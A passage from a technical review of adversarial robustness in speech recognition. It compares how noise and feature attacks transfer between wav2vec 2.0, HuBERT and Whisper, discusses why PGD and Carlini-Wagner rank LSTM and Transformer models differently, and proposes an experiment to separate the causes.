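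| Noise made for | Receiving model | Clean WER | WER with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | HuBERT large | 2% | 5.0% to 19.1% |
| HuBERT large | wav2vec 2.0 large | 2% | 3.9% to 12.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | Whisper small | 4% | 4.1% to 4.9% |
| HuBERT large | Whisper small | 4% | 4.1% to 5.2% |

White noise of the same strength and length hardly affected wav2vec 2.0, so loudness alone probably does not explain the transfer between the CTC models. The error rates cover the whole recording, including the clean parts. Within the three seconds of noise, the median error rate reached 55.6% on HuBERT in the strongest setting but was zero on Whisper in every setting.

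Xie and colleagues attribute Whisper's resistance to its architecture. Its decoder can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged passage, and its encoder can draw on the clean audio before and after the noise. Whisper also receives a spectrogram, whereas wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT process the raw waveform. The experiment does not separate these causes from one another or from Whisper's training. A decoder alone is probably not enough. SpeechBrain's Transformer has a decoder too, but the noise in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, which also came from wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, ruined most of its transcripts. That was a much harder test, however, because the noise covered the entire recording and the attack optimised it for thousands of steps.

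An attack published in the same month did transfer between Whisper and the CTC models, starting from Whisper. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, do not add noise to the waveform. They convert the recording into features with WavLM, a self-supervised speech model, change those features by up to 10% of their norm, and turn the result back into sound with a vocoder. Over 50 steps, the attack adjusts the change to make Whisper small less likely to output the correct transcript. The resulting audio caused these error rates:

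| Model | True WER |
|---|---|
| Whisper small (source) | 75.4% |
| Whisper large | 53.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | 42.1% |
| HuBERT with CTC | 39.8% |

When Liao and colleagues left out the part of the objective that attacks the transcript, Whisper small's error rate on the rebuilt audio was only 6.6%, so rebuilding the audio did not itself cause the errors. Ten listeners transcribed the altered speech with an error rate of 5.5%.

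The two results are compatible because they concern opposite directions of transfer, and one attack adds noise to three seconds while the other rebuilds the whole recording. Their budgets can't be compared, since a 10% change in WavLM's features has no equivalent in decibels of added noise. WavLM was also one of the pretrained models whose transcripts partly matched the attacker's sentences in *Watch What You Pretrain For*. Changing its features may directly alter what wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT rely on, even though the gradients come from Whisper. Most of the ordinary waveform attacks, such as PGD, that Liao and colleagues ran on Whisper small transferred poorly to both CTC models, which agrees with the barrier that Xie and colleagues found in the other direction.

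## Why the two attacks rank the models differently

When Olivier and Raj moved from PGD to Carlini-Wagner, they changed two things at once. The goal went from any wrong transcript to a chosen sentence, and the algorithm went from 100 gradient steps under a fixed noise limit to 5,000 under a shrinking one. Either change could have reversed the order of the LSTMs and Transformers, and later comparisons have not separated them:

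| Goal | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Attacks without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong transcript | Transformer harder to attack in 2022, no clear difference in 2024 | No comparison | Transformer slightly harder to attack |
| A chosen sentence | No conclusive comparison | LSTM harder to attack | No comparison |

Two teams ran targeted PGD, but their results don't fill the gap in the bottom row. Żelasko and colleagues stopped after seven steps and almost never produced the target phrase. Das and Chau ran up to 2,000 steps, but all their models had Conformer encoders.

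### Two goals, two distances

Both rankings can be correct. Suppose model A makes its first error when the noise reaches a size of 1 but outputs the attacker's sentence only at 10, while model B makes its first error at 2 and outputs the attacker's sentence at 3. B withstands more noise before making any error, but A withstands more before outputting the attacker's sentence. In the 2022 comparison, the LSTMs behaved like A and the Transformers like B.

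The two distances are partly dependent because the attacker's sentence is itself a wrong transcript, so a model cannot output it with less noise than it takes to cause an error. As *TransferBreaker* points out, a strong enough guarantee against untargeted attacks would therefore also rule out targeted ones. For example, if B made no errors with noise up to size 4, noise of size 3 could not make it output the attacker's sentence.

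The distance to the nearest wrong output and the distance to a chosen target can differ much more in a speech recogniser than in an image classifier. A classifier with ten labels has nine wrong outputs, and the target is one of them. A recogniser with 5,000 word pieces has about 10^37 possible ten-token transcripts. The nearest wrong transcript may be a misspelling, so the noise needed to produce it is a poor guide to the noise needed to produce a particular sentence.

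The published noise levels are consistent with this explanation, although Olivier and Raj do not compare them in this way. On SpeechBrain's Transformer encoder-decoder, PGD caused a 63% error rate at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, and Carlini-Wagner reached its targets at an average of 37 dB. Making the model output a chosen transcript therefore took only about 1.4 times as much noise as getting most words wrong. On the LSTM encoder-decoder, PGD ruined the transcripts at 25 dB, while Carlini-Wagner averaged 14 dB and still missed a third of its targets. A chosen transcript therefore took about 3.5 times as much noise as a ruined one, or more.

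In Lu and colleagues' work on universal noise, changing the attack's goal reversed the ranking of the two models, though the models differed in output stage and neither was an LSTM. The targeted attack by Żelasko and colleagues apparently needed louder noise on the Espresso Transformer than on DeepSpeech 2, which is harder to reconcile with a general rule that LSTMs resist being pushed toward a chosen transcript.

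An LSTM might be easy to disrupt but hard to steer partly because it carries state from frame to frame. A change at one frame alters the state for later frames, which helps an attacker who wants any error but hinders one who wants a particular sentence, because noise that produces one word may disturb the next. This explanation is conjecture, and attention in a Transformer also lets a change at one position affect all the others. An experimenter could test it by adding noise to a tenth of a second of speech and measuring how far the output changes in each model.

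Targeted and untargeted attacks also suit different claims. For image classifiers, Athalye and colleagues treat targeted attacks as harder for an attacker to achieve, and robustness to untargeted attacks as harder for a defender to show. By that standard, anyone who claims that Transformers are robust needs the PGD ranking to be right, which it is only if PGD came close to the strongest possible untargeted attack on both models.

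### Fixed noise or a fixed result

PGD and Carlini-Wagner also measure different quantities: the damage at a fixed noise level, and the noise needed for a fixed result. For a single goal, these are two ways of reading the same curve, and they can disagree only if the models' curves cross. Suppose an untargeted attack causes these word error rates:

| SNR | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 45 dB | 5% | 12% |
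| 40 dB | 10% | 35% |
| 35 dB | 30% | 50% |
| 30 dB | 80% | 65% |
| 25 dB | 98% | 85% |
| 20 dB | 101% | 102% |

The ranking depends on the noise level at which the models are tested. C is more robust at 40 dB, D is more robust at 30 dB, and there is almost no difference at 20 dB. The ranking also depends on the error rate if that is fixed instead. The attacker needs louder noise on C to make the model get half the words wrong (about 33 dB, against 35 dB on D), but louder noise on D to make it get 80% wrong (about 26 dB, against 30 dB on C).

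Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed comparing whole curves instead of single points. For a classifier f, the curve gives the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified with a change no larger than ε:

$$R(\varepsilon) = P\big(\text{there is an } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \text{ and } f(x') \ne y\big)$$

Here d measures the size of the change and y is the correct label.

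Such crossings occur in real models. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked image classifiers trained with different defences. With a peak limit of 1/255, a model trained on adversarial examples had an error rate of 38%, and one trained with a robust loss had 43%. At 4/255 the order reversed, with rates of 68% and 57%, and at 8/255 the rates were 92% and 73%. They also proved that for any two separate sets of noise limits, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every limit in the first set and the other at every limit in the second. Of the 22 recent conference papers they checked, 12 reported results at only one limit.

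Crossing curves probably do not explain the 2022 reversal, because Olivier and Raj ran PGD at several noise levels and ranked the models on the results across all of them. The Transformers also did better under both the peak limit and the L2 limit. The choice of noise level matters more for the 2024 results, since Pizarro and colleagues used noise so loud that every model was close to total failure.

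### How gradients can mislead an attack

The rankings could also differ because one of the attacks searched badly. In their 2018 study of image defences, Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine depended on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that the design of a defence causes. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They distinguish three causes:

- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because part of the computation is not differentiable or is numerically unstable.
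- *Stochastic gradients* change from one run to the next because the defence is random.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* become uselessly small or large in a very deep computation.

The 2022 models had no defences, so vanishing and exploding gradients are the most plausible of these problems. Athalye and colleagues found them in defences that repeatedly feed the output of one computation into the next. An LSTM has a similar structure, so the gradient that links a late output to an early sound passes through every frame in between. Multiplying the gradient by 0.98 at each frame leaves less than 1% of it after 250 frames, while multiplying by 1.02 makes it grow about 140-fold. LSTM gates are meant to keep this factor close to 1, and a Transformer layer connects distant frames directly.

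Recurrence could therefore make it harder to coordinate the audio changes needed to make an LSTM output a whole target sentence. Recurrence would matter less to an untargeted attack, which can cause errors by changing the sound near each word. This would fit the direction of the reversal, but nobody has measured these gradients in the two SpeechBrain models.

Masking can also come from the loss function. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace some PGD failures to cross-entropy, whose gradient is

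$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Here z denotes the model's scores, p the resulting probabilities, and y the correct label. When the model is almost certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so all the terms are nearly zero. Computer arithmetic can then round them to exactly zero.

Croce and Hein demonstrated this on an image classifier by dividing all its scores by 10, 100 or 1,000. This doesn't change the classifier's decisions, because the highest score stays the highest. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero on the original model, and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. The same attack found far more adversarial examples on the rescaled model.

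In speech recognition, this effect could weaken an untargeted attack much more than a targeted one. Suppose a decoder gives one correct word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.999. In an untargeted attack, their weights in the gradient are 0.1 and 0.001, so the first steps act mainly on the less probable word. In a targeted attack, the attacker's words usually start with probabilities close to zero, so each has a weight close to 1. High confidence on clean speech would therefore make a model look robust to untargeted PGD without protecting it from Carlini-Wagner. The Transformers showed this pattern in 2022, but Olivier and Raj do not report each model's confidence.

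Label smoothing limits confidence but creates a different problem for an untargeted attack that reuses the smoothed training loss. That loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the smoothed targets exactly, a point that Fu and colleagues derive for classifiers. The gradient there is zero, so the attack has no direction to follow if the model has learned its targets perfectly.

An unsuitable step size can also make an attack fail. In tests by Fu and colleagues, a smoothed image classifier was 64% accurate under ten PGD steps, each a fifth of the noise limit. Using 20 steps of half that length weakened the attack, and accuracy rose to 75%. They think larger steps help the search escape a bad direction. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss made almost no difference (74%), whereas an attack that restarted 18 times with different target classes cut accuracy to 25%.

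Croce and Hein's remedy, Auto-PGD, starts with steps twice as long as the noise limit and checks its progress at intervals. It halves the step length and returns to the best point found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. Using cross-entropy loss, the models they tested had an average accuracy under attack of 54.0% with Auto-PGD and 54.8% with the best standard setting. A fixed step size therefore usually does little harm, although an average can hide a serious failure on one model.

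AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients. It lowered the reported accuracy of 13 image models by more than 10%. It works on classifiers that give each input a single label, so speech researchers would have to adapt it before using it on transcripts.

### Signs of a poor search in 2022

Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, list standard checks for attacks that fail because of a poor search. Some of the published speech results already serve as partial checks:

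| Check | Expected result if the search works | Evidence from LSTMs and Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Compare one step with many | Many steps do at least as much damage | Espresso failed this check with label smoothing and passed without it |
| Double the number of steps | Little change | Not reported for the 2022 pair |
| Start from several random points | Little change | Not reported for the 2022 pair |
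| Use an attack without gradients | Less damage than PGD | The genetic attack did much less damage to the Transformer |
| Use noise made for another model | Less damage than the model's own noise | DeepSpeech 2 noise harmed Espresso as much as Espresso's own PGD noise |
| Allow very loud noise | The attack always succeeds | Carlini-Wagner missed a third of the targets on the LSTM encoder-decoder |

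A model could pass these checks and still have unsound gradients, as the defence in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* shows. If a model fails one, a stronger attack probably exists.

Masking can only make a model look more robust than it is, so it could have produced the reversal in two ways. If PGD searched badly on the Transformer, the LSTM may be more robust for both goals. If Carlini-Wagner searched badly on the LSTM, the Transformer may be more robust for both. Some evidence supports each explanation.

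For the Transformer, the evidence comes from treating Carlini-Wagner as an untargeted attack, since a transcript that matches an unrelated target sentence has a WER of about 100% against the correct transcript. In their Whisper study, Olivier and Raj made SpeechBrain's Transformer output the target sentence for all 17 recordings, at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 37 dB. PGD caused a WER of only 76% on the same model at 35 dB, with about 1.3 times as much noise. It therefore seems that noise at a similar or lower level can do more damage to this model than PGD's did. The comparison is rough, because the noise level varied between recordings and the Carlini-Wagner attack took 2,000 steps, compared with 200 for PGD.

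PGD may also have fallen short because it maximizes the loss rather than the word error rate. In a ten-word sentence with one token per word, one noise could lower the probability of a single correct token to e^−20 and leave the other nine close to certain. The loss would be about 20, with one word wrong. Another noise could lower the probability of every correct token to 0.2 and make a wrong token more likely in each position. The loss would be 16.1, with all ten words wrong. PGD would therefore favor the first noise, even though it causes fewer errors. A targeted attack avoids this problem because its loss stays high until every word of the new sentence is likely.

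Carlini and colleagues note that a targeted attack can outperform an untargeted one in practice, even though it is harder in theory. They also recommend counting an input as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it. If one attack works only on the first of two recordings and another only on the second, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds every time. Carlini and colleagues consider it unhelpful to report that one model resists the first attack better and another model the second, especially if one of the attacks is weak.

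This objection does not fully apply to the 2022 reversal, because disrupting a transcript is different from making the model output a chosen sentence. But the untargeted ranking should still include the Carlini-Wagner recordings. Adding their true WER to the PGD plots would show whether the Transformer is still ahead of the LSTM at about 37 dB.

The label-smoothing ablation by Żelasko and colleagues also supports the masking explanation, but it used Espresso and a seven-step attack. It does not show that masking occurred in SpeechBrain's Transformer over 100 steps.

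The Transformers did slightly better than the LSTMs under two attacks that don't use gradients, the genetic attack in 2022 and 2024 and Kenansville in 2024. This is evidence that gradient masking is not the full explanation. But both attacks use loud noise and are far from the worst case, so the Transformers' advantage might not hold against the most effective faint noise.

Carlini-Wagner's 66% success rate on LSTMs suggests that the search ended too early. Olivier and Raj set the noise limit high at first, so the attack should eventually have reached every target. Other teams later came close to full success on LSTM encoder-decoders, but still needed more noise than on Transformers. An incomplete search therefore explains the missed targets more easily than all of the extra noise LSTMs needed.

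Olivier and Raj credit the Carlini-Wagner objective with overcoming masking on the Transformer, but their version uses the model's ordinary loss, as PGD does, instead of the 2018 margin loss. If Carlini-Wagner does overcome masking, the more likely reasons are that it searches longer, starts with a loose noise limit and is targeted.

### Other differences between the experiments

The 2022 tests used 100 steps of PGD against every model. The number of steps could affect the two architectures unequally, as Das and Chau's attack also progressed more slowly against the decoder than against the CTC output.

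The optimiser is a less likely cause. PGD follows the current gradient, while Carlini-Wagner uses Adam, which averages the current gradient with earlier ones. Athalye and colleagues consider the choice of optimiser far less important than whether the attack is iterative. But Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is the strongest on every model and that an attack's settings can change its success rate by an order of magnitude.

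Vocabulary size cannot explain the difference between the two encoder-decoders in 2022, because both used the same 5,000 word pieces. It complicates comparisons with wav2vec 2.0, which outputs characters. An attacker targeting wav2vec 2.0 has to get several times as many tokens right to produce the same sentence, but each token is one of only 31 symbols.

The recordings and targets were also the same length for both architectures, but that length may have widened the gap. If an LSTM is harder to steer over many frames, a long sentence would increase its advantage in robustness over the Transformer. Short recordings may have helped Pizarro and colleagues reach almost every target on their LSTMs. Isolating the effect of length would require running the same attack on the same two models with both short and long recordings.

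Decoding is another possible source of error. An attack may produce the target transcript under greedy decoding but fail under beam search, as the quieter examples from 2018 did. A language model can add a further mismatch if the decoder uses it to choose the transcript but the attack's loss does not include it. Olivier and Raj used no external language model in 2022, while some of the 2024 models had one.

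The number of recordings matters less than the number of trained models. The 2022 reversal is based on one LSTM encoder and one Transformer encoder, and Pizzi and colleagues found that two LSTMs can differ as much as an LSTM and a Transformer do. More recordings would make the result for each model more precise, but they would not show whether another LSTM behaves the same way.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

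A fair test would run both algorithms with both goals on all four combinations of layer type and output. The LSTM and the Transformer would each have one version with CTC output and one with an attention decoder. All four designs would use the same training data and vocabulary, similar numbers of parameters, and no label smoothing. Training each design three times, for 12 models, would give a first indication of how much results vary by chance. The CTC models should have their own encoders, unlike the 2022 CTC models, which shared theirs with the encoder-decoders.

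Each model would then face four attacks:

| Goal | Fixed noise limit | Shrinking noise limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong transcript | Raise the loss on the true transcript and measure true WER | Lower the limit whenever true WER is at least 50% |
| A chosen sentence | Lower the loss on the target and measure the success rate | Lower the limit whenever the model outputs the target |

The 50% threshold prevents a single misspelling from counting as success. All four attacks should use the same number of steps, the same optimiser and an L2 noise limit. The energy penalty can wait for a separate test, so that only the treatment of the noise limit differs between the columns. The attacks with a fixed limit would run at several levels, for example every 5 dB from 15 to 45 dB. The attacks with a shrinking limit need only one run per recording to produce a whole curve, since the experimenter can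 sort the finished examples by noise level, as Carlini and colleagues suggest.

Every model should receive the same recordings and target sentences. With 300 recordings, the margin of error for a success rate near 50% is about 6 percentage points, compared with 10 for 100 recordings. The experimenter should measure each altered recording's WER against both the true transcript and the target sentence, so that noise from a targeted attack also counts towards the untargeted result. On a smaller sample, the experimenter should double the steps, try at least ten random starting points, and add a single-step attack and an attack without gradients.

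The possible explanations predict different results:

| Cause of the reversal | Any wrong transcript | A chosen sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's goal | Transformer harder with both algorithms | LSTM harder with both algorithms |
| The treatment of the noise limit | Transformer harder with a fixed limit, LSTM harder with a shrinking one | Transformer harder with a fixed limit, LSTM harder with a shrinking one |
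| A poor PGD search on the Transformer | LSTM harder after a thorough search | LSTM harder |
| A poor Carlini-Wagner search on the LSTM | Transformer harder | Transformer harder after a thorough search |
| Chance differences between trained models | Order varies between training runs | Order varies between training runs |

No study published by October 2026 appears to have compared Carlini-Wagner and PGD attacks across LSTM, CTC and Transformer models. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues compared LSTM-type models with Transformers in 2026, but only under Carlini-Wagner. *TransferBreaker* tests only untargeted attacks, and none of its models is an LSTM. Xie and colleagues conclude that CTC models and encoder-decoders need separate threat models, but they base this on how untargeted noise transfers between pretrained models.

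Computing time may be one obstacle. With seven noise levels for each attack that has a fixed limit, the full design needs 16 runs per recording, or 57,600 runs for 12 models and 300 recordings. At five minutes per run, this would take 200 days on one graphics card.

A much smaller experiment, using the code that Olivier and Raj released, could test the main explanations on the original models. It would run targeted PGD for 5,000 steps on the LSTM and the Transformer at several noise levels, and measure the true WER of the Carlini-Wagner recordings. If the LSTM also resisted targeted PGD better than the Transformer did, the difference in rankings would more likely come from the attacker's goal than from the algorithm. If the Carlini-Wagner recordings raised the Transformer's WER more than PGD did at the same noise level, the Transformer's advantage under PGD would be at least partly due to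 a weak attack.
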